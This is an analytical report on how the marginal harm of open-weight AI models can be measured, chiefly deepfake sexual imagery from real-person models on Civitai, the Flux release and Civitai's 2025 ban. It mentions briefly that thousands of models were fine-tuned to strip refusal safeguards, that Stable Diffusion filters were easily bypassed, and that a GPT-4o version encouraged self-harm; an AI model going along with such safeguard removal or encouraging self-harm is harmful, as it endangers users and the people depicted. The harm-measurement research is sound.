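# How Open Model Fine-Tuning Communities Change the Rate of Specific Harms: What Can Be Measured

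## What it means for an open model to raise the rate of a harm

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or sound in response to a request. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that its developer sets through training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer access over the internet. The provider of such a closed model can log requests, filter them, or cut a user off. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on a private machine, alter it and pass it on. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen language models have open weights, as do the Stable Diffusion image models. Many people call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that most developers of open-weight models withhold the training code and data.

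Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but changing an existing one can cost very little. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which might teach it to draft legal documents or handle a language its developer neglected. A cheap form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Models store their weights in large grids of numbers. For a grid of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two smaller grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplying these gives a correction with the same shape as the original grid, and the software adds the correction to the original. The two smaller grids hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original, so the result is a small add-on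 file that a hobbyist can make and share.

People share these files on model hubs. Hugging Face is the main hub, and Civitai specialises in image generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traces family trees in which a base model has many generations of descendants. A variant is any of these descendants, whether its maker fine-tuned the base model, merged it with another or compressed it to run on weaker hardware.

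Developers usually train language models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) defines "uncensoring" as any technique that deliberately removes those safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of text models have been fine-tuned for this purpose. It adds that users can easily switch off any filter shipped with open weights, and that developers cannot recall a model once they release it. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted its closed model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found the new one encouraging self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b.

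*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, no way to withdraw it, and weak monitoring. Running a model locally lets a hospital keep patient data on its own machines, but it also lets someone make sexual images of a colleague in private. The amount of abuse a release adds therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from these properties alone.

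### The marginal effect

The marginal effect of a release is a difference between two rates:

marginal effect = rate of the harm with the release − rate of the harm without it

Investigators can, in principle, count how often a harm occurs after an open model is released. They can only estimate how often it would have occurred without the release, because the release did happen.

In a hypothetical case, a certain kind of abuse happens 100 times a month. A developer publishes an open model, and some months later the figure is 160. Investigators establish that the offenders used the open model in 90 of the 160. The figure of 90 is the raw attribution. It counts the abuses in which offenders used the model, but doesn't show how many the model caused.

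Offenders now commit 160 abuses a month, 90 with the open model and 70 with other tools, up from 100 before the release. If the rate would have stayed at 100 without the release, the marginal effect is 60, and the other 30 cases involving the open model are substitution, meaning that offenders would otherwise have used other tools. If other tools were improving anyway and would have raised the rate to 130 by themselves, the marginal effect is 30, and 60 of the 90 cases are substitution. The investigators' files are identical in both scenarios, which differ only in the estimated rate without the release.

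The number of cases traced to the model is not a safe upper limit on its effect either. A release can draw attention to a practice and bring in newcomers who then use some other app, or a commercial service can run on the open model without anyone recognising it. In the example, if the rate would otherwise have dropped to 60, the marginal effect is 100, more than the 90 cases investigators traced to the model.

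The same subtraction can separate the effect of a fine-tuning community from that of the base model. Suppose that, in the example where the rate would have reached 130 anyway, the base model with no shared variants would have raised it to 135. The base model then accounts for 5 of the additional 30 abuses and the community for 25. This split matters in practice because a developer decides whether to publish weights, while a hub decides which variants to host.

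Capability uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available, and researchers can measure it in a laboratory before anyone has come to harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own open models, uses the term "differential harm" for uplift, defining it as a change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. Turning uplift into a rate requires knowing how many people try. If 1,000 people a month attempt some abuse and a tool raises the success rate from 10% to 16%, successes rise from 100 to 160 a month, provided the number of attempts stays the same. More people may well try if the tool is easier to use. If nobody attempts a task, even great uplift on it would have no marginal effect. Uplift also depends on the person's skill. A skilled Photoshop user could fake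 a nude photograph long before generative AI, so the uplift for that person is modest. It is large for a classmate without that skill, and many more people lack the skill than have it.

The estimated increase also depends on what the world "without the release" is assumed to contain. The usual baseline includes every model and tool already in circulation, so it shifts with each new one. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each raise the rate of a harm by 5 per cent over the previous level, for example, the total increase is 63 per cent. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

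### From a release to a victim

An open model can lead to harm through several steps. A developer releases a base model, other people make variants, users download them and generate outputs, some of those users distribute what they made, and someone is harmed. Data get scarcer along the way because the early steps happen on a few public websites that log activity automatically, while the later ones happen on private computers and in closed chats, among people who have strong reasons not to disclose what they did.

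The release is on public record, and variants are nearly as visible because Hugging Face listings carry a tag naming the parent model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used this tag to count variants of about 1,500 mainstream language models. It excluded variants with five or fewer downloads, but a burst of spam in June 2024 still distorts its series. It also excluded copies that only repackage a model for use on home computers. That exclusion suits the report's aim of comparing the influence of American and Chinese developers, but those copies are among the more interesting files for someone studying private misuse.

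Hugging Face keeps running totals of downloads, but they are harder to interpret. It registers a download whenever a person or program requests a model file. By this measure, the models Lambert and Brand track had reached 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the figure of a year earlier. Automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the number. It also excludes traffic through other hubs, and a company that serves a million customers from its own copy of a model may count as a single download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to models that have gone through two or more rounds of modification, so the base model's name may be a poor guide to what the user got. Lambert and Brand find that downloads track other measures of use well, but this finding applies to broad trends among mainstream language models. Their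 series omits text-to-image models, which matter most for sexual imagery.

Little data exist on what open models generate once people run them. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a person might run one: on a private computer, on rented general-purpose cloud machines, or through a company that hosts the model and answers requests. The developer sees none of this use by default, and only the hosting company routinely knows which model is in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed that such hosts, and the hubs, could publish periodic figures on queries and downloads. Some hosted data already exist, and they show that a model's use is only loosely connected to the number of variants built on it. Lambert and Brand report that Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many hosted models, fell from 37.4 per cent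 in January 2025 to zero a year later. (OpenRouter gave them only the ten most used models each month, so zero means outside the top ten.) Yet roughly a tenth of new variants on Hugging Face still had Llama as their base. No equivalent source exists for private computers. Tse and colleagues suggest watching abuse on comparable closed services and testing publicly hosted variants, but concede that neither replaces the missing data.

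Some of the material becomes observable again when people distribute it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected posts from three websites between November 2024 and September 2025. They read 1,000 opening posts on one request board and found that 86.1 per cent asked for AI-made sexual imagery of someone. Post counts are hard to interpret, though, because a single post on one of the sites may hold a few images or thousands. Users of that site also choose the category labels, so a change in labelling can look like a change in behaviour. A count of posts also does not show which model made the images, so it cannot provide even a raw attribution.

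The people in those requests were often girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates, and most seemed to be private individuals. Many will presumably never find out. Counts of victims come from those who find out and report it to the police, a hotline or a platform. The counts also depend on where and how hard an organisation looks. A hotline that doubles its staff may record twice as many cases even if the amount of harm hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-made intimate imagery and fraud as well documented, but say systematic data on their prevalence and severity is still limited.

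### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues brought this form of the question about marginal effect into the debate over open models in a February 2024 paper. The debate was already heated by then. Users had easily got round the filters on Stable Diffusion after its release in August 2022, and Llama's weights had leaked in March 2023. The paper's 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models, but the paper gives its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

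*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase societal risk from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. It proposes six steps for assessing this risk, based on threat modelling in computer security. Its analysis of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, illustrates each step.

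1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures and of people they know.
2. **Establish the existing risk without open models.** Photoshop and face-swapping software had served this purpose for years, and by 2020 users of a single bot on a messaging app had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Platforms can remove such images, and a non-profit coordinates the removal of known ones across sites.
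4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open model to depict one specific person, after which people with no expertise can use it. Closed providers can at least enforce guardrails.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk.** The models run on a phone or laptop, which makes stopping their spread infeasible. Acting against variants tailored for abuse, and against the images, is feasible.
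6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Models already released will stay in use however safe future ones become.

The second step requires something close to the 100 or the 130 in the invented example, and much of the literature fell short on it. Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven types of misuse, scored it on all six steps, and found six of the seven incomplete. On the fourth step, which bears most directly on marginal effect, they found no evidence in four studies and partial evidence in two.

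| Type of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Kapoor and colleagues' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (personalised scam emails) | None | No analysis of whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Cyberattack using malware | None | No comparison with web search or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Shows cheaper text, but not demand for it or real-world effect |
| Biological weapons | None | No comparison with information already online |
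| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Little direct comparison with closed models |
| NCII | Partial | Links growth to open models, without comparing closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Clear | Shows a low starting level and that most computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models |

The framework scores how complete an argument is and gives its verdict in words, so even the clear mark for CSAM is not an estimate of additional abuses per month. The study in question, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff in 2023, found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the material on the forums it examined. Because the starting level was so low, new images could not have replaced many earlier computer-generated ones. The finding does not show whether the new images displaced or added to the rest of the material.

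Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk "considerable" for NCII and low for automated vulnerability detection, the search for exploitable flaws in software. The second judgement is now less well supported. It rested partly on the absence of known cases in early 2024 and on an assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real attacks. Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models and defences did.

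Kapoor and colleagues say that a study that omits the baseline has not shown that open models raise a harm, though they stress that its analysis may still be sound. Such a study has not shown that the effect is small, either. People who want proof of harm before restricting releases will read a row of "none" scores as a reason to go ahead, while those who want proof of safety will read it as a reason to wait. The framework gives no basis for choosing between these positions, and it doesn't weigh benefits against risks.

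### Counts since 2024, and two attempts at a counterfactual

Later researchers have produced many more counts of models, downloads and posts than causal estimates. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still called it unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones, and in November of that year Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations fail to measure models systematically against baselines. Part of the explanation must be that counts take less work. A program can count listings on a hub overnight, while estimating a counterfactual requires a long series of data from before the event and something comparable that the event did not affect.

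Two studies did estimate what would have happened otherwise, though neither concerns the release of an open model. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) uses the launch of ChatGPT, a closed service, on 30 November 2022 as its event. It fits a trend line to weekly reports of malicious internet addresses before that date, extends the line, and compares it with what followed. Reports jumped by about 1.12 million a week, on a starting level near 3.9 million. Weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by about 720 and then kept climbing. Extending the earlier trend is better than assuming a flat line, which in the invented example would mean assuming 100 when 130 was possible. But the main analysis has no control series, although the method allows one and Luu and Samuel recommend it. The estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed around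 the end of 2022, including people's willingness to file reports.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, and a week later a leading site for sexual deepfakes shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared the deepfake section of each of three other websites with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of the same site's other pornographic sections that had followed the same path beforehand. On the first site, the deepfake section then had about 737 more posts a week than its control. To check whether chance could explain this gap, they repeated the analysis on each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected, and the deepfake section's gap ranked first of 27. On the second site, posts labelled AI-generated rose by about 103 a week relative to the control, while posts labelled as fakes showed no clear change.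 The third site had been offline for much of late April, so its large increase is harder to interpret.

The study interprets the result mainly as displacement, the movement of users to other sites after one closes, plus some growth. But the gap on the first site began to open in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act and six weeks before the American vote. The study also has no weekly series for the site that closed, so it cannot show how many of the additional posts came from people who had moved from there.

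## Models of real people on Civitai and the release of Flux in August 2024

Civitai's records document an early step between a model's release and harm to a victim, when hobbyists fine-tune an image model on photographs of one person and post the resulting file for others to use. The forum posts that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted come near the end of that process. Civitai allowed models of real people until it banned them in 2025, as long as the example pictures on a model's page were not sexual. Uploaders tagged their models and the site showed each model's download total, so an outsider could count tags and downloads with a short program.

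Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) made two counts from such records in *Deepfakes on Demand*. The counts are easy to confuse because the abstract gives the size of the first and, two sentences later, the share of women in the second.

### A count by tag and a count by hand

For the first count, Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". They concluded from an initial look that nearly all of these were meant to produce photorealistic images of an identifiable person, so they counted them all as deepfake models. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and four in five were LoRA files. Uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely, since more than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag and one of the people portrayed had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

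The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts had uploaded only one model, and one had uploaded 975, nearly 3 per cent of all the models. The 100 most popular models drew about 1.4 million downloads, close to a tenth of all downloads, and 97 of them portrayed women. Users had tipped the makers roughly $1,500 for the whole collection, so tips can't have been much of a motive, though some makers may have earned money elsewhere.

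The second count covers fewer models in more detail. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. Black Forest Labs released Flux, a family of open image models, in August 2024. The researchers excluded copies of the base models, models with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai or 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, and anything on Civitai that wasn't a LoRA. They labelled the remaining 15,349 models by reading names and descriptions and looking people up on Google. They counted a film character as a real person if the example pictures were photorealistic, because such a picture of Walter White, for example, also shows the actor Bryan Cranston.

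Of the 2,083 models labelled by hand as deepfakes, 2,008 (96 per cent) portrayed women, judging by the name. That percentage applies to the hand-labelled sample, not to the full collection of 34,439 models. The tags also suggest that most of the models portray women, with 6,883 "Celebrity" models tagged "female" and 99 tagged "male", but four-fifths of the collection had neither tag.

The sample also allows a comparison between the two model families on Civitai. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the study's totals.

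| LoRAs sampled on Civitai | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Models of real people | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Real-person share of downloads | 8.5% | 21% |
| Average downloads, real-person models | 950 | 665 |
| Average downloads, other models | 1,300 | 1,367 |

Real-person models made up a much larger share of the Flux sample, although in both families they averaged fewer downloads than other models. The 250-download floor therefore probably removed a larger share of them than of the rest. The name search is a bigger problem. It found only 1,884 real-person models on Civitai, compared with 34,439 that had the "Celebrity" tag. Uploaders had little reason to put "SD" in a model's name in 2023, when nearly everyone on the site used some version of Stable Diffusion, but someone uploading a Flux model in late 2024 had good reason to write "Flux". The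 differences between the two columns may therefore partly reflect which uploaders named the base model.

### Reading the jump

Hawkins and colleagues also plotted the "Celebrity" models by month of upload. Uploads had been growing since late 2022, jumped in August 2024, and reached almost 2,400 in December, the last month covered, compared with a monthly average of about 1,300 over the whole period. Because Flux came out that August, they call its release "a seminal moment" for access to deepfake generators. They suggest that Flux produced better pictures than earlier open models and was cheaper to customise, which is a plausible explanation for the jump.

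The 35 per cent and 11 per cent don't test this idea, and neither does the study's finding that 44.3 per cent of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai in December 2024 portrayed real people. These figures are shares of the models built on each family, and they can arise without any additional deepfake models. Suppose that before Flux, hobbyists uploaded 1,000 real-person models and 4,000 others each month, all based on Stable Diffusion. When Flux appears, the makers of 700 of the real-person models and 1,300 of the others switch to it. Real-person models now make up 35 per cent of Flux models and 10 per cent of Stable Diffusion models, almost the same as in the sample, but their monthly total is still 1,000.

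The December figure likely comes from the same filtered sample, which would give it a further weakness. A model uploaded that month had only a few weeks to reach 250 downloads, so the December group would include only models that were downloaded quickly. If models of famous people attract a burst of early interest, the figure would overstate their share.

The monthly count of all "Celebrity" uploads is better evidence, because it would stay flat if makers had only switched to Flux. A before-and-after study could project the trend from before August 2024 and compare it with actual uploads, as Luu and Samuel did with cybercrime reports. But the difference would also include the effects of anything else that changed that month.

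A comparison series helps to remove those other changes. Suppose the earlier trend predicts 1,500 real-person uploads in a month and there are 2,100, a gap of 600. Suppose also that uploads of fictional-character models on the same site were 20 per cent above their own trend, perhaps because Civitai had attracted more users. The same 20 per cent increase would have taken real-person uploads to 1,800, leaving 300 unexplained.

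Models of fictional characters are a good candidate for the comparison series because there are so many of them. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorted 87,042 models by their tags in December 2023 and put 65 per cent under fictional or virtual characters and entertainment. This group overlapped relatively little with models of real people. But makers of character models could also use Flux. If Flux raised both series, the comparison would subtract part of its effect on real-person models and measure only how much more it raised them than character models.

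Hawkins and colleagues do not report two series that would help interpret the Flux total. The first is the number of real-person models still being built on Stable Diffusion, which would show how much of the total was substitution. The second is the number of different people portrayed. When a better base model comes out, makers may use it to remake models of their old subjects, which would raise uploads without exposing anyone new.

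Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, assembled a larger dataset that could supply much of this. It covers 40.6 million images and 231,252 models published on Civitai up to the end of 2024, and the model records include publication dates, tags and base model details. Other researchers can request it. The paper gives monthly totals only for images. These grew by 57 per cent between July and December 2024, so some growth is to be expected in almost any count from the site. They did not jump in August, when they rose 12.5 per cent after rising 18.5 per cent in July. This gives weak support to Hawkins and colleagues. A general surge in activity would probably have shown up in the images too, but people can post many more images without making any more models.

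The share of images that Civitai rated as unsuitable for work hardly changed, from 81 per cent in July to 80 per cent in December. This does not rule out sexual misuse of Flux, because the site prohibited sexual pictures of real people and anyone making them had reason to keep them elsewhere.

Civitai also banned paid requests for depictions of real people between 17 and 22 August 2024. The ban could have pushed some activity into ordinary uploads or deterred some makers. A monthly chart cannot separate its effect from that of Flux, though weekly counts might. There were only about 20 paid requests a month, so they are unlikely to explain much of a jump in a series running to thousands.

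*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares ten families of open video models, including Alibaba's Wan. In searches of Civitai, Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos attributed to these families and 91 per cent of the ordinary ones, so its high share of sexual videos does not show a strong link with sexual content. On Reddit, Wan had 40 per cent of the mentions in sexual forums and 16 per cent in ordinary ones, which suggests an unusually sexual following. A model's share of sexual content has to be compared with its share of ordinary content to distinguish such a following from general popularity.

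On this evidence, Flux probably increased the supply of real-person models, but the published figures can't establish whether the increase was 5 per cent or 50.

### What people paid for

Civitai's paid requests, called bounties, show what some users wanted and couldn't find or make themselves, while uploads show what makers chose to offer. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62 per cent asked for a LoRA, which the buyer and everyone else could reuse. Payments averaged between five and six dollars.

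Ghosh and colleagues first split the requests using Civitai's own ratings of the example pictures. They classed a request as not safe for work if any of its pictures had an adult rating, and 43 per cent of requests did. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assign a theme to each remaining request based on its text and pictures, having chosen it after testing two models against one person's labels for 150 requests. GPT-4.1 marked 315 requests as deepfakes. A human reviewer checked them all and rejected 16, leaving 299.

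For the adult-rated requests, GPT-4.1 received only titles and descriptions, because it would not process the most explicit pictures. It flagged 31 requests, and the reviewer accepted 24. The total came to 323 deepfake requests, 6.7 per cent of the market, and 289 of them were for deepfakes of women.

The figure of 24 is probably too low. A classifier that read only the text would have missed a request that showed a woman's photograph without naming her. The reviewer also checked only the requests that GPT-4.1 had flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover anything it missed. Some of the other 299 requests may also have had a sexual purpose. Ghosh and colleagues classed them as safe for work because of the ratings of their example pictures. GPT-4.1 was instructed to label a request as a deepfake before considering whether it was sexual, so a request with mild pictures and sexual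 wording could be among them. Most bounties were also for tools, which a buyer can use for purposes the request never mentioned.

Demand was moderately concentrated, with the most active fifth of deepfake requesters posting about 56 per cent of the requests. Ghosh and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every requester posts the same number and approaches 1 when one person posts nearly all of them. It was 0.45 for deepfake requests, 0.37 for adult requests and 0.41 for the rest. These gaps are small, and with only 323 requests, a few busy accounts could produce them. Requests seem less concentrated than uploads in Hawkins and colleagues' data, where one account had posted 975 models. Banning the most prolific uploaders might therefore slow supply noticeably, but banning the most active requesters would leave many others in place.

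The market's small size is a poor measure of total demand. Users could usually download a model of a well-known actress for free, so they had reason to pay mainly for models the catalogue lacked. Requests for deepfakes also continued after the August 2024 ban.

### How the count depends on the definition

Four research teams have counted models of real people, and their totals range from under 1,000 to over 34,000. Wagner and Cetinic counted add-on files with a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records and found 33,804, or 15 per cent of the total. Wei and colleagues used a list of 35 tags, which included "celebrity" but also "realism" and "model". In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs with 99 keywords taken from the hubs' rules, then had GPT-5 classify the results by what each model's page advertised.

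| Study | Latest models included | What counted as a model of a real person | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Any of 35 tags | 20,490 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | The tag "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Civitai's own flag, add-on files only | 33,804 |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | Keyword search, then GPT-5 | 935 |

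The second and third totals are close despite resting on different labels, which is reassuring. The last is much smaller, even though it covers more sites and counts each version and copy separately. Civitai's ban explains part of the difference. The search method must explain part of it too, because Wang and colleagues looked only for models that openly advertised a prohibited purpose, using about ten keywords for each type. Their search could easily miss a file with only a woman's name in the title. The 97 per cent fall from 34,439 to 935 therefore combines a real change in the number of models with a change in how they were counted.

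Deletions also distort trends within a single study. Hawkins and colleagues could collect only the models still on Civitai when they looked, so their monthly chart omits any deleted before then. If 2 per cent of models disappeared every month, a steady 1,000 uploads a month would look, two years later, like growth from about 620 to 1,000. Gradual deletions make the long-run rise look steeper than it was, but they would not produce a sudden jump in one month.

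A rough check on deletion is possible for images. *Civiverse* (2024), which Wagner and Cetinic built with another researcher, has 6,546,165 Civitai images for October 2023 to April 2024. Their later dataset has 6,529,610 for the same months, about 0.25 per cent fewer. Few images seem to have been deleted, unless the later dataset reuses the earlier records. The check covers only images, and models of real people were more likely to attract complaints.

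Tags are an even less reliable guide to sexual intent. Only 46 of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models had the tag "nsfw" and 77 had "nude". Civitai prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", so uploaders who openly labelled a model as sexual risked having it removed. Less direct tags were far more common, with 4,998 models tagged "sexy" and 2,975 tagged "pornstar". Some file names also disguised the names of the people portrayed, and Wagner and Cetinic had to convert the altered spellings back into ordinary letters to identify them.

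The tags may also overstate sexual use. Wagner and Cetinic suspect that popular tags make a model easier to find, which would give uploaders a reason to add "sexy" to almost anything. A fan may want a model of an actress just to put her in a film poster. The share of these models that people used for sexual pictures therefore lies somewhere between 0.1 per cent and nearly all, and the tags don't narrow that range much.

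To learn more than the tags show, Wagner and Cetinic read the training captions stored in model files. Among the most downloaded models of all kinds, about half of those with readable captions had at least one sexual term in the captions. But makers usually leave captioning to software, and the most popular captioning tools take their vocabulary from an anime site with many sexual labels, so a sexual caption may reflect the software more than the maker's purpose.

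Users can also combine files. One of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai, with 363,060 downloads, had a name that referred to nudification but did not depict a specific person. A user can load it alongside a model of a real person whose tags are not sexual, and neither file's record will show the combination. Wei and colleagues found that 37 per cent of the sexual images in their data came from models with no sexual label.

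### Why 14.9 million downloads give no rate of victimisation

A rate of victimisation is the number of people in a defined population who are portrayed sexually without their consent over a given period. Downloads are only indirectly related to that number. Someone who downloads a file may never open it, or may make thousands of pictures with it. Civitai also lets users generate images on the site without downloading a file. A count of 14.9 million downloads could equally mean about 149,000 sexual images, if one download in a hundred led to a single image, or about 373 million, if half of them led to 50 images each.

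Even an exact count of images would not show how many victims there are, because many of the models portray the same people. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 individuals, accepting a name only when at least two of three language models gave the same one. At least that many people are portrayed, since the method could recognise only people with a public record, but fewer may be victims of sexual imagery, because some of the image models may never have produced any.

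Most victims may well be people who don't appear in the hub's records. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 24,105 sexual deepfakes posted on one anonymous forum over six weeks in early 2026. An estimated 55.8 per cent, based on a classifier, portrayed people who were not celebrities, and requests for such people outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one. The classifier was right for 88 of 100 test images, so the exact split is uncertain, and a forum built around requests will attract people with someone particular in mind. Still, the contrast with Civitai's catalogue of actresses and singers is large, because newer tools can work from a single photograph. A user who wants to abuse a classmate doesn't need to train a model of her or publish one.

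Cui and colleagues' data also show how far the supply of models can differ from their use. Flux was the base for 29.5 per cent of the fine-tuned models that forum members shared. But a commercial detector that guesses which model made an image attributed only 15.3 per cent of the fully synthetic images to Flux, and 42.4 per cent to the Stable Diffusion family. Judging by these images, Flux's share of the models overstates its share of the abuse by about a factor of two, though the detector makes mistakes and people may have used some of the shared models elsewhere.

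Civitai's records show that thousands of makers supplied tens of thousands of models of real people, overwhelmingly women, and that users downloaded them millions of times and sometimes paid for more. This is good evidence of supply and decent evidence of interest in pictures of famous women. Counting victims has to start with the people portrayed, through surveys, police reports or the images themselves. Most of the private individuals on the forum Cui and colleagues studied would never appear in a hub's records.

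## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people

Civitai's ban grew out of a dispute over card payments. The site sells memberships and "Buzz", a currency users spend on generating images, and in spring 2025 payment companies were pressing it to restrict what it hosted. It tightened its rules on 23 April. *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, describes the changes. Civitai prohibited depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped makers from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, but it continued to host the models.

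These concessions didn't satisfy the card processor. On 20 May Civitai warned users that card payments would stop on the 23rd, but the processor left a day early. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) says the company kept the April rules anyway because other processors would not begin talks without them. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, however innocent, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai said it had to do this to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent and had been signed into law on 19 May. Standard card payments returned in October, according to Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025).

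Civitai's commercial motive makes the ban's effect easier to measure, because the payment companies' timetable probably had little to do with how many deepfakes people were making that month. Had Civitai acted because abuse was surging, abuse might have fallen back afterwards even without a ban.

### What a removal can reveal

A new base model such as Flux spreads gradually, and users need time to learn it, so its effect on abuse is hard to separate from ordinary growth. Civitai's ban, by contrast, quickly removed tens of thousands of files from their main public site and left models of fictional characters in place. If the removed models had been causing abuse, the number of new abusive images should have fallen soon afterwards, and most sharply for the people those models depicted.

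That prediction fails if users already had copies or could get them elsewhere. Users had downloaded the "Celebrity" models 14.9 million times by the end of 2024, and Wagner and Cetinic point out that the ban could not remove files from private machines or channels. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes a Telegram channel for non-consensual pornography where users urged one another to download models before Civitai deleted them. Some complained that they were too late. "The removal of those models really affect me," one prolific creator wrote. This is direct evidence that the ban inconvenienced one abuser, but he wrote it within days of the announcement, and it doesn't show that he or anyone else made fewer images.

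Removing models does not fully reverse the effect of releasing them, because people can keep using stored copies. Suppose 1,000 people each make one abusive image a week with models from Civitai. If 800 have already saved the models they use and another 100 find them on other sites, the ban prevents 100 images a week, even though all 1,000 people might have needed Civitai to host the models originally. A study of the ban would therefore estimate how much harm continued hosting was adding by May 2025, which could be much less than the harm the site had added since 2022.

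The stored copies should become less useful over time. A LoRA works only with the base model it was made for, or a closely related one, so users who switch to a newer base model need new add-ons. They may also want models of people who were unknown in 2025. An effect that is not visible in June 2025 might appear a year later, so no change in the first month would be weak evidence that the ban had failed.

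### Where the models went

Archivists had started copying well before the ban. Wang and colleagues studied a site that catalogues files from other hubs. Of the models with a prohibited purpose added to it in April 2025, 79 per cent arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They describe this as a migration, but so many additions in one day look more like bulk copying by a few archivists than thousands of makers each deciding to move.

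In July, 404 Media published *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a spreadsheet of the models Civitai had deleted, with each one's name, old address and hash. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash even if they have different names. This mattered because the people re-uploading the models gave them names such as "Test model". The reporter entered details from the spreadsheet into the archivists' search page, which led to copies on Hugging Face, where more than 5,000 of the deleted models were hosted.

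The 5,000 re-uploaded models equal about 15 per cent of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, but the two figures come from different collections. Hawkins and colleagues counted models by their makers' tags and stopped in December 2024, while the reporter started from a list of models deleted after the ban, five months later. 404 Media puts the number deleted at 50,000 or more, which would make the re-uploaded share about 10 per cent. That larger total is plausible, because there would have been about 46,000 "Celebrity" models by the ban if makers had kept adding them at December's rate of almost 2,400 a month, and some models of real people never had that tag.

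Both percentages are lower bounds on the share of models that survived. The reporter could find only copies that the archivists had indexed, so the count omits files on private computers, in closed chats and on hubs the index didn't cover. It also omits models retrained from the same photographs, because the new files would have different hashes.

Some models probably disappeared from public view. One member of the archiving project told Maiberg that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up", because Civitai had made them inaccessible sooner than expected.

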